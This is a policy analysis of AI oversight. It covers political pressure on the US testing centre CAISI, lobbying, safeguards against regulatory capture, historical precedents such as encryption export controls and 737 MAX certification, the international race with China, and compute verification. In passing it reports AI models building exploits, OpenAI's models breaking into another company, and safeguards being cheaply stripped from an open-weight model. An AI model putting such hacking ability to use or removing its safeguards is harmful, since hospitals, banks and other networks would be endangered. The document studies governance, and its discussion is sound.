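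Unstable leadership probably did more damage. In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in about April Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. According to the same article, three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to the two men.

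In November the Associated Press reported that, according to two former government officials, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Critics feared that the administration might politicise the centre's decisions or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

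The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It replied that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people".

Both accounts rely on anonymous officials but support each other, and the White House did not deny them in its reply. Neither shows that anyone changed a test result. By August, when members of Congress began asking why, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI models. Outsiders therefore could not look for signs of interference by comparing its findings with those of other testers.

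An informal arrangement also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a White House official asks the centre to delay a report and the acting director agrees, there may be no order for Congress to demand or a court to review. A formal transfer would at least make clear who was in charge.

### A government that buys and promotes AI

The US government has its own reasons to want powerful models on the market soon. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, directed the national security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the memorandum also calls for reliable, controllable systems and for cooperation with companies on securing data centres, which could include joint testing and research.

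As large buyers, the armed forces can insist on models that report their own work accurately, and they may discover faults that a company would have missed. But their interests differ from the public's when a model is dangerous because it works well. A model that can break into a well-defended network threatens hospitals and power stations, and an intelligence agency may want it for that same ability. The National Security Agency, whose director decides under the June executive order which models need special treatment, was reportedly using Mythos against Chinese networks.

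The government also promotes the industry. Its officials want the United States to lead in AI, so they don't welcome a test result that delays an American model, even if no company complains. Companies know this when they negotiate. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described companies offering the administration ideas in August to keep federal contracts flowing while they worked with it on secret safety measures. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress took about 20 years to separate the two roles.

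Britain has a milder version of this conflict. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the institute's extra £120 million together with £60 million more for a state fund that invests in British AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised a new public biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in free use of their models. Because the gift goes to the laboratory, it gives the companies no direct influence over the institute. But it could be worth more than the institute's new funding, and it gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models the institute tests.

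The institute is also close to ministers. In September its vice-chair, Jade Leung, who once worked at OpenAI, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce as well (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Ministers need expert advice, but an adviser who helps shape a policy may find it awkward when her own institute publishes evidence against it. Nothing suggests that the appointment has affected any test.

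### Lobbying and election money

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but they disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman of OpenAI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who favour light, nationally uniform rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million, twice CAISI's annual budget, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Direct lobbying costs much less. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million.

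The industry's campaign groups outspent the groups that favoured safety rules, but the newsletter Transformer judged after the November elections that the industry groups had done poorly and the safety groups had done well. It also judged that AI had decided few races. Campaign money is less useful to a company when voters already care about the subject, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

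Lobbying may achieve more where few people are watching, such as in late amendments to a bill or the wording of a technical standard. After passing their AI law, New York's legislators removed its yearly audit and cut its maximum fines, although this does not prove that lobbying was the reason. Access can matter as much as money. For example, Stan reported that selected companies saw the White House's unpublished review framework. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to examine companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations towards a new White House ballroom.

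A company can also capture a regulator by asking for more regulation, and Anthropic's spending raises this risk. Stronger rules may benefit the public and still suit the company that helped write them. Independent officials would have to judge Anthropic's proposals and its opponents' proposals on the same evidence.

### Safeguards and their side effects

Fixed terms protect both officials who displease a president and those who have grown too friendly with industry. This protection has not been reliable in the United States, where President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, four years before his term was due to end. Staggered terms would still make it slower for one president to replace a whole board. A rule allowing removal for neglect or misconduct, with published reasons, would make it possible to remove some of the officials who deserve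 it.

Charging the industry for its own regulation would free an agency from yearly arguments over its budget. Raising CAISI's budget to the British level would take about $70 million a year. Even if Anthropic paid all of it, it would spend only about 0.1% of its annual revenue. But companies may expect something in return. The US Food and Drug Administration negotiates its fees with drug companies every five years, and the agreements include targets for how quickly it reviews their products. To avoid such bargaining, Congress could set the levy by formula and leave review times to the agency.

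Publishing reasons helps prevent both failures, because a decision made as a favour is harder to explain in public. Downing Street published a letter to the prime minister from the AI Security Institute (2026) the day after it was dated, and the institute released a technical report on Zero Energy. Even when test questions stay secret, an agency can publish its standard, its conclusion and any disagreement among its experts. Of these safeguards, publishing reasons seems to have the fewest side effects.

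Courts can check whether officials followed the law and had evidence for a decision, as Anthropic's case against the Pentagon showed. But a company that loses money when an agency blocks its model can usually sue, while a hospital that might suffer a cyberattack next year usually cannot sue over the approval of a model. Officials who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to approve too many models. Congress could reduce this imbalance by letting states or public-interest groups challenge approvals, though this would cause more delay.

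With several evaluators, no single captured or obedient body controls the evidence, and one test can make up for the limits of another. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private company that tests AI models, found that the model had a 39% success rate on Irregular's "hard" hacking challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, so Irregular's tests could still measure further progress when Zero Energy no longer could.

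The benefit depends on who controls the results. Suppose a model is dangerous and each evaluator independently has a 30% chance of missing the danger.

| Arrangement | Chance that the public hears of no danger |
|---|---|
| One evaluator, which must publish | 30% |
| Three evaluators, which must all publish | 3% |
| Three evaluators, with the developer choosing one report to publish | 66% |

A developer that can choose which report to release needs only one of the three evaluators to miss the danger, and a politician with the same choice would have the same advantage. Evaluators who use similar tests will also miss the same things, so the chance that all three miss a danger would be higher than 3%. More evaluators also raise more false alarms. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly calling a safe model dangerous, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three will do so. An agency would need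 to weigh their reports rather than block a model whenever one of them objected.

Most of these safeguards need legislation in the United States. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to question CAISI's capacity and independence, and counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a law to make the centre independent of the White House would need either many Republican votes or President Trump's signature.

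## What happened when governments controlled earlier commercial dual-use technologies

For a Congress that wanted to regulate frontier AI, encryption, chemicals, genetic engineering and aircraft are closer precedents than nuclear power and the weapons laboratories. Private companies were developing or selling the first four while governments tried to limit the danger, whereas the state created the other two and owned much of them. Controls on chemical plants and aircraft have lasted for decades, but those on encryption collapsed, and the US rules on genetic engineering have never fully covered private companies.

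### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armies and intelligence agencies, and US law treated it as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign sale. When banks and software companies began to need it too, officials tried to separate civilian from military products by the strength of their encryption. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that this failed because a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

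Officials measured the strength of encryption by the length of the key. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export some products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed roughly 5,500 years to break a 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's standard for unclassified data.

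No law limited encryption inside the United States, but the export rules had much the same effect. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and making two versions of a product was expensive, so many companies sold the version with weaker encryption everywhere. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Diffie co-invented the method that secures internet commerce and testified against the government's policy, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success.

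In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip. Telephones with this chip would have strong encryption, but two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to police with legal authority. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of 320 public comments on the plan were favourable. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. From the end of 1996 the government let companies export products with 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way of recovering keys. It retreated from that condition in 1998, the same year a machine costing less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

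Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it online. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never decided whether officials may require a licence to publish software, and a developer of open-weight models could raise the same question today.

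Under the January 2000 rules, a company could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a technical review, and could ship if it heard nothing within 30 days. Many sales to foreign governments still required a license, but officials rarely refused one. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) counts 842 approvals and nine refusals in the 2000 fiscal year.

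Participants disagree about what defeated the plan for government access to keys. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed about a dozen of them and concluded that the industry's fear of losing foreign markets was decisive. A trade association had found 143 foreign encryption products on sale in 1993, against 133 American ones. Richard George, a former technical director at the National Security Agency, gave more credit to the court rulings, but a White House official recalled that they never came up in briefings for the president. Stewart Baker, then the agency's general counsel, said nobody had looked closely at the industry's claim about foreign markets. The interviewees were recalling events 25 years later, and their accounts concern access to keys more than export licences. For exports, Diffie and Landau also stress the internet and open-source software,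 which programmers in many countries could copy and improve, leaving no company to hold responsible.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Factories use some of the same ingredients to make plastics, pesticides and ink, so the treaty also covers private plants. It sorts chemicals into three lists, from nerve agents with almost no peaceful use to substances that industry makes in bulk. Companies report what they make to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit some of the plants.

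The burden on most companies was light. At a 1997 hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Commerce Department official expected about 2,000 American plant sites to report. More than 90% would fill in a three-page form with their location and general level of production. About 140 firms would have to report in detail, and inspectors would visit about 40 sites a year. If a company refused entry, the government would get a search warrant. British officials collect information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

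The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) records that inspectors had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries by August 2025, or about 170 a year. By then, member countries had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared.

Much of the American chemical industry campaigned for this treaty. It had a reputation to repair after Agent Orange, the toxic defoliant used in Vietnam, and the 1984 gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. It also earned very little from weapons, and in 1990 Occidental, a large manufacturer, refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas. Companies could also lose sales if the US stayed out, because members may not trade the chemicals on the two stricter lists with countries outside the treaty. A White House fact sheet, FAS's *Industry strongly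 supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, cites the industry's estimate that this could put $600 million of annual sales at risk. The White House was lobbying for ratification, but the trade ban would give companies a reason to support the treaty even if the true figure were much lower. Industry representatives had also helped to write the inspection procedures, including the protections for trade secrets.

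Smaller businesses were less enthusiastic. Kevin Kearns, who represented medium-sized firms at the hearing, complained that large companies could afford the paperwork more easily. Critics of AI regulation make a similar complaint now. Steve Forbes, the magazine publisher, argued that nobody could verify a ban on weapons that people can make in a basement. He had a point, since a Japanese cult had made its own sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Senator John Kerry replied that no such treaty could be foolproof, and that the alternative was no inspections at all.

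Syria's case showed the limits of inspection. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but it hid other parts of its programme and kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors suspected this but could never confirm that its declaration was complete. Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) includes a briefing that mentions at least two more sites Syria might have to declare, 13 years after joining.

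A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection", which only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's council can stop. No country has ever asked for one. The organisation's staff cannot investigate the use of chemical weapons on their own initiative, according to the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Routine inspection therefore seems to work well for companies that sell plastics, but much less well against a government that wants weapons.

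### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s scientists learned to move genes from one species to another. Some of them worried about creating a dangerous microbe by accident, and in 1974 they called for a pause in certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. They focused on accidents and largely set aside deliberate misuse.

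The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into rules in June 1976. The rules banned some experiments and set four levels of laboratory containment for the rest. Committees at each university checked compliance, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its federal money. That penalty didn't affect companies that paid for their own research. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, had opened two months before the rules were issued.

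Congress considered several bills to extend the NIH rules on recombinant DNA research to everyone, but passed none. Many companies said they would follow them voluntarily. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the rules binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so local regulation evidently did not drive companies away.

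Competition put pressure on researchers to break the rules even where they applied. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the results, and the public learned of the breach from a journalist. This kind of work caused no known epidemic, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. It is hard to say how much the precautions achieved, because the danger turned out to be smaller than many scientists had feared.

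Companies now make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. They can screen orders by checking the customer and comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal research funding. Under the 2024 version, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy from suppliers that screened. Privately funded customers could still buy from suppliers that did not, so privately funded work remained outside the rules, as it had been in 1976.

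In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether they had done so, and in September 2026 the government was still promising a new version on its website. A bill from Senator Tom Cotton would instead put the duty on suppliers, whoever their customers are (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In June, AI companies joined researchers and biotechnology firms in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to Legis1. Suppliers that already screen have an interest in such a law because rivals that don't screen currently avoid the cost.

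### Aircraft

A company cannot put a new airliner into passenger service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft meets published standards. The FAA also oversees the factory and can ground the aircraft later. In Anthropic's June 2026 policy essay, Amodei called for government power to block AI releases and named the FAA as his model.

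The FAA delegates some of its certification work to employees of the manufacturers, a practice Congress has encouraged, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains. This spares the agency from hiring thousands more engineers, and the people who designed a part usually understand it best. But they work for a company that wants the aircraft approved on schedule.

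Aviation's overall safety record is excellent. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. The worst recent failure of certification involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail, and some FAA staff who needed to know did not learn of the change. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

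Government investigators found that weaknesses in the FAA's procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the 737 MAX's software, according to AIN (2021). Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the agency, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash, later than many foreign regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that even during the retesting, Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted when the software failed.

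In December 2020 Congress reformed delegation but did not end it. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that the FAA must approve the employees who act on its behalf, and that manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must also run safety management systems, which look for hazards continuously, and Congress authorised more than $75 million to strengthen the FAA's technical staff. Two months later the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* still questioned whether the agency could spot future high-risk problems at Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. This was a manufacturing fault rather than a design fault, and the FAA was supposed to oversee manufacturing as well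 as design.

Fortune (2026) raises the same doubts as Lyons about certifying AI models before release and recommends safety management systems that evaluate them continuously. Aviation already uses both methods, so these doubts are a stronger argument against relying on a single test before release than against regulating AI as the FAA regulates aviation. The larger difference between aviation and AI is that aviation standards draw on a century of crash investigations, and AI has nothing comparable.

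### Five conditions for effective control

Five conditions account for much of the difference between these cases. Control is easier when there are few producers, the technology depends on something physical that officials can see, people agree on what counts as harm, companies gain from common rules, and inspectors can check what companies do.

| | Few producers | Physical bottleneck | Agreement on harm | Industry gains from common rules | Ability to inspect |
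|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | No | No | No | No, it lost exports | Products, but not copies |
| Chemicals | Few for the most dangerous | Plants and ingredients | Yes | Yes | Good at declared plants |
| Genetic engineering, 1976 | Yes, at first | Weak | Disputed | Partly | Weak at companies |
| Aircraft | Yes | Factories and aircraft | Yes | Yes | Good, but reliant on manufacturers |

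Four chosen cases cannot establish a general law. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers only four. Someone who picked other technologies might have found other conditions, and it is easy to find reasons for an outcome that is already known. The conditions also don't guarantee success, since aircraft came close to meeting all five and the FAA still certified the 737 MAX.

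The history of encryption is somewhat better evidence, because it shows one technology under changing conditions. Controls held while a few companies sold special equipment, mainly to governments, and gave way once many countries made encryption software and ordinary businesses needed it. However, the Cold War ended at about the same time, which also weakened the case for export controls.

### Where AI models fit

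Few companies make hosted frontier models, which customers use through the developer's own servers, just as few companies make airliners. The data centres that train these models are also easier to find than a basement laboratory. In both respects, hosted frontier models are much closer to aircraft than to encryption.

People agree more about the harm of some AI capabilities than others. Hardly anyone wants a commercial model to help strangers make a pathogen, so a rule against that would have support similar to that for the ban on chemical weapons. Hacking ability is closer to encryption, because defenders need it to find flaws like those in PHP and intelligence agencies want it for themselves. A government may therefore find it easier to get agreement on limits for biology than for cybersecurity, even if the danger from hacking is more immediate.

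AI companies could gain from common rules, as the two-company game shows, and several have asked for them. But an AI developer may have to delay or weaken its main product, whereas the chemical industry could give up nerve gas and still make plastics. No AI agreement yet includes a trade ban that makes it expensive to stay out.

Inspectors can test a hosted model before release, as the AI Security Institute has done, and the developer can keep records of how people use it. But customers can connect the model to new tools after the test, whereas an aircraft design stays the same until the manufacturer changes it. A public agency would also depend on people who work for the developer, as the FAA depends on manufacturers' employees. It could reduce that dependence by choosing some tests itself and repeating a sample of the developer's.

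Open-weight models meet fewer of the conditions. Only a few organisations can train the strongest ones, but anyone can pass on a copy. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and those chips are harder to notice. People disagree about whether wide access is a danger or a protection against concentrated power. Common rules could also hurt companies that publish their models, as Sacks fears.

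Outsiders can examine an open-weight AI model more freely than a hosted one, but they cannot see what most users do with it. The Bureau of Export Administration had a similar difficulty in 2000, when it admitted that open-source encryption was harder to control than proprietary encryption. Open-weight models may be even harder to control. Baker recalled that the National Security Agency worried little about encryption from small developers because it expected them to make mistakes it could exploit, whereas someone who downloads an AI model gets an exact copy of a large company's work.

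The best time to control an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it, because the parameters are hard to recall afterward. DNA screening works on the same principle, since a supplier can refuse an order but cannot easily get the DNA back after shipping it. A regulator could require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them too, and to withhold the parameters if the model proved too dangerous.

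## Whether one country can restrain its companies while others compete

A US regulator could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous open-weight model, but it has no authority over a Chinese company that publishes an equally capable one. Opponents of regulation conclude that strict national rules would only help foreign rivals take the lead. In 2025 OpenAI warned the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that year, and supporters said America would otherwise lose to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this argument that a country should win first and deal with the dangers later.

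The two-company game can show the objection at its strongest. Suppose company A is at home and company B is abroad, and only the home country penalises haste. With the expected penalty of 1.25 used earlier, the profits are as follows, with the home company's first:

| | Foreign company is careful | Foreign company is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Home company is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Home company is fast** | 2.75, 1 | 0.75, 2 |

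The home company now earns more by being careful, whatever its rival does. The foreign company pays no penalty, so it still earns more by going fast. The home company therefore earns 1 and the foreign company earns 4, whereas each would have earned 2 without the rule. The rule makes one of the two companies careful, but the careless one gets most of the profits and can spend them on stronger models.

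### What the objection has to assume

This result holds only if the home country has no influence over the foreign company, but it may have some if the company wants to sell there. Suppose the home country closes its market to any company that goes fast. A foreign company that gets a quarter of its payoff of 4 from that market would lose 1, which is what it gains by going fast against a careful rival. If it gets more than a quarter there, it does better by being careful. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the United States influences aviation safety worldwide by refusing entry to airlines that fall below its standards.

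Precautions must also cost the home company more than they bring in. If customers' trust added more than 1 to its profit, the company would earn more than the 2 it could have made without the rule, even against a fast rival. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that good rules often help companies, but the two figures he cites are not strong support. In a pilot of NIST's voluntary risk framework, 67% of participants said the framework had streamlined their work, but companies that expected it to be a burden could stay away. European AI investment grew 80%, but investors were also investing heavily in AI in many countries with very different rules.

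The race also has to be close. A company that is six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still release first. How long its lead lasts depends on whether its engineers can keep building during the tests. If testing stops all other work and adds three months to each new model, a rival without that delay catches up after two models. If the engineers can start the next model while the tests run, the company loses three months only once and keeps the other three.

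Abiri argues almost the opposite, that AI leads are too short to be worth much. A country that drops its safety rules to stay ahead accepts lasting risks for an advantage that may disappear within months. The two replies are hard to combine, because a country needs a long lead to wait comfortably but gains least from hurrying when leads are short. Even a short lead could matter if AI began to speed up its own development, because the leader might then pull steadily further ahead, as Emery-Xu and colleagues warn.

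The table also counts only the companies' profits. The rule lowers the home company's profit by 1, so it still benefits the home country if it prevents more than 1 of harm there. Abiri thinks that a country endangers itself when it develops AI quickly and carelessly, at first through cyberattacks and disinformation and later through biological weapons and AI that nobody can control. The Hugging Face attack supports him, since OpenAI's models broke into another company based in the United States. This seems the best of the replies, but it covers only the harm that a country's own companies cause. The rule wouldn't stop criminals from using a foreign model to attack the country's hospitals.

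### How far ahead American companies are

The best American and Chinese models score close to each other on general tests of ability. Abiri cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26% in January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025. *US vs China*, an anonymous website that collects such statistics, gives a gap of 2.7 percentage points from the 2026 index, so the gap may have stopped closing. A lead of a few points on a leaderboard is hard to convert into a lead in months.

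Hacking ability is a better measure of the American lead in months. A November 2026 joint report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China cites a September finding by an American developer. The developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the American lead is about five months. The developer competes with Zhipu and might exaggerate the threat, but NIST also judged Zhipu's model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model so far.

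China is much further behind in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the buildings' power capacity from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

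Some Chinese developers are building on a larger scale. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a report in July that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had finished the site, which uses only Chinese chips, and had switched on part of it. A gigawatt is more than three times the 286 megawatts that Cottier and Bye estimate for the AI buildings at Horinger. But they thought only two of the other leading Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so much of the Z.ai site's capacity may not have been in use.

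Chinese companies have kept their models close to American ones with far fewer chips, partly by using the chips more efficiently and partly by copying. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce the models' abilities. This weakens foreign competition as an argument against delaying a release, because rivals cannot copy answers from a model they cannot use. It does not weaken the same argument against slowing research. Copying also cannot fully explain how Chinese companies keep up, since Zhipu caught up with a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations.

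### Chinese models inside American companies

Many American companies now run Chinese models themselves. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

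A ban on sales therefore gives the United States little leverage over these developers, because they have few American sales to lose. The United States could instead restrict the Americans who use their models. The committees' report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Airbnb would probably obey such a rule, but a model may be hard to recognise once someone has adapted and renamed it inside another product.

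Criminals would not obey restrictions on AI. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks within days.

Foreign open-weight models are about five months behind American ones, so American limits on AI hacking ability may delay criminals by that long at best. Defenders could use the time to find flaws before attackers do, as Project Glasswing's partners did. But the flaws would have to be fixed as quickly as they were found, and a regulator would have to plan for the ability becoming freely available.

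The committees' main remedy is an American open-weight alternative at a competitive price. This would make companies less dependent on China, but it would also put more models into circulation that no one can recall. China might reduce the problem for its own reasons. According to the report, its government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

### How China restrains its own companies

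Chinese companies also have to follow rules. Since 2023, developers of generative AI for the public have had to file details of their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". According to Abiri, the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. By comparison, the White House's request delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 by 12 days.

Researchers disagree about how strict the Chinese system is. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar whom Abiri quotes, calls it "strategically lenient" because officials avoid holding companies back in global competition, and they dropped a plan for blanket licensing before issuing the final rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, considers the same rules "quite heavy-handed". Much of the regulatory effort goes into controlling what chatbots tell the public, and keeping a model off forbidden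 political subjects doesn't necessarily limit its ability to hack into a bank.

The Chinese government can evidently delay a commercial product, so it is too simple to object that China would never restrain its developers. It is harder to know whether China would act on the same dangers that the United States would, and whether either government could tell that the other was restraining its companies.

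### Why some think only international control will do

If both governments penalised haste, both companies would be careful and earn 3. But each government could help its own company by quietly dropping the penalty, and no regulator has authority over them. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that national standards can govern how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and America does not, Americans bear most of the harm. But they compare one country's restraint in a race to develop a military technology to hoping that "unilateral disarmament will lead to world peace".

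They classify forms of control by who enforces them (professionals and companies, states, or an international body) and by whether they apply to a technology's development, its spread or its use. They find that only one multilateral arrangement, nonproliferation combined with norms about use, has a strong precedent for powerful military technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and to accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. An AI version would confine the strongest models to a few countries and give everyone else access through hosted services.

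Such an arrangement is relatively easy to start because powerful states keep their advantage. They can even begin without other countries' consent, as the United States did with its controls on chip exports. But because they keep that advantage, the arrangement would not stop the United States and China, which would both be members, from racing each other. It would also fail if either let its companies publish their strongest models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that China's State Council has ordered the development of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

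Limits on the leading powers would address the race directly, but the precedents for them are much weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The chemical weapons ban is not an obvious exception, because armies could use other weapons instead.

Governments could also give the most advanced work to a single international body. American officials proposed this for nuclear technology in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal plan, which failed. An international monopoly would need less intrusive inspections, because a country that cheated would start far behind, but members would give up some sovereignty. Belfield's proposed allied project would be a partial version of such a monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which approach is most feasible.

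They also see an opportunity that did not exist in 1946, because private companies now do most of the development and a government can fine a company much more easily than it can punish another state. That advantage may shrink as states take more control of AI, and a country may become less willing to accept limits as it grows more confident of winning.

### What inspectors would have to check

Some proposals would create an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until it had met a common safety standard. Inspectors would need to know where each country's advanced chips were and whether those chips were being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. They would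 also have to measure the size of each training run, confirm that the safety tests were conducted honestly, and look for undeclared data centres.

Chips are the natural place to start, because algorithms and data are easy to copy, while manufacturers of the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML, makes. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory to the data centre. An authority could then concentrate on a limited number of sites, much as chemical inspectors do with declared plants.

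Satellite images can help to find those sites, but they reveal little about what happens inside. The upper end of the estimate for Horinger is almost four times the lower end, and neither figure shows what the chips are computing. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a training run used 40% of that, it would take the following time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Site | Capacity in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
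|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | Under 3 days |
| Horinger, central estimate | 81,000 | 36 days |
| Horinger, low estimate | 36,000 | 80 days |
| A hypothetical hidden site | 8,000 | About a year |

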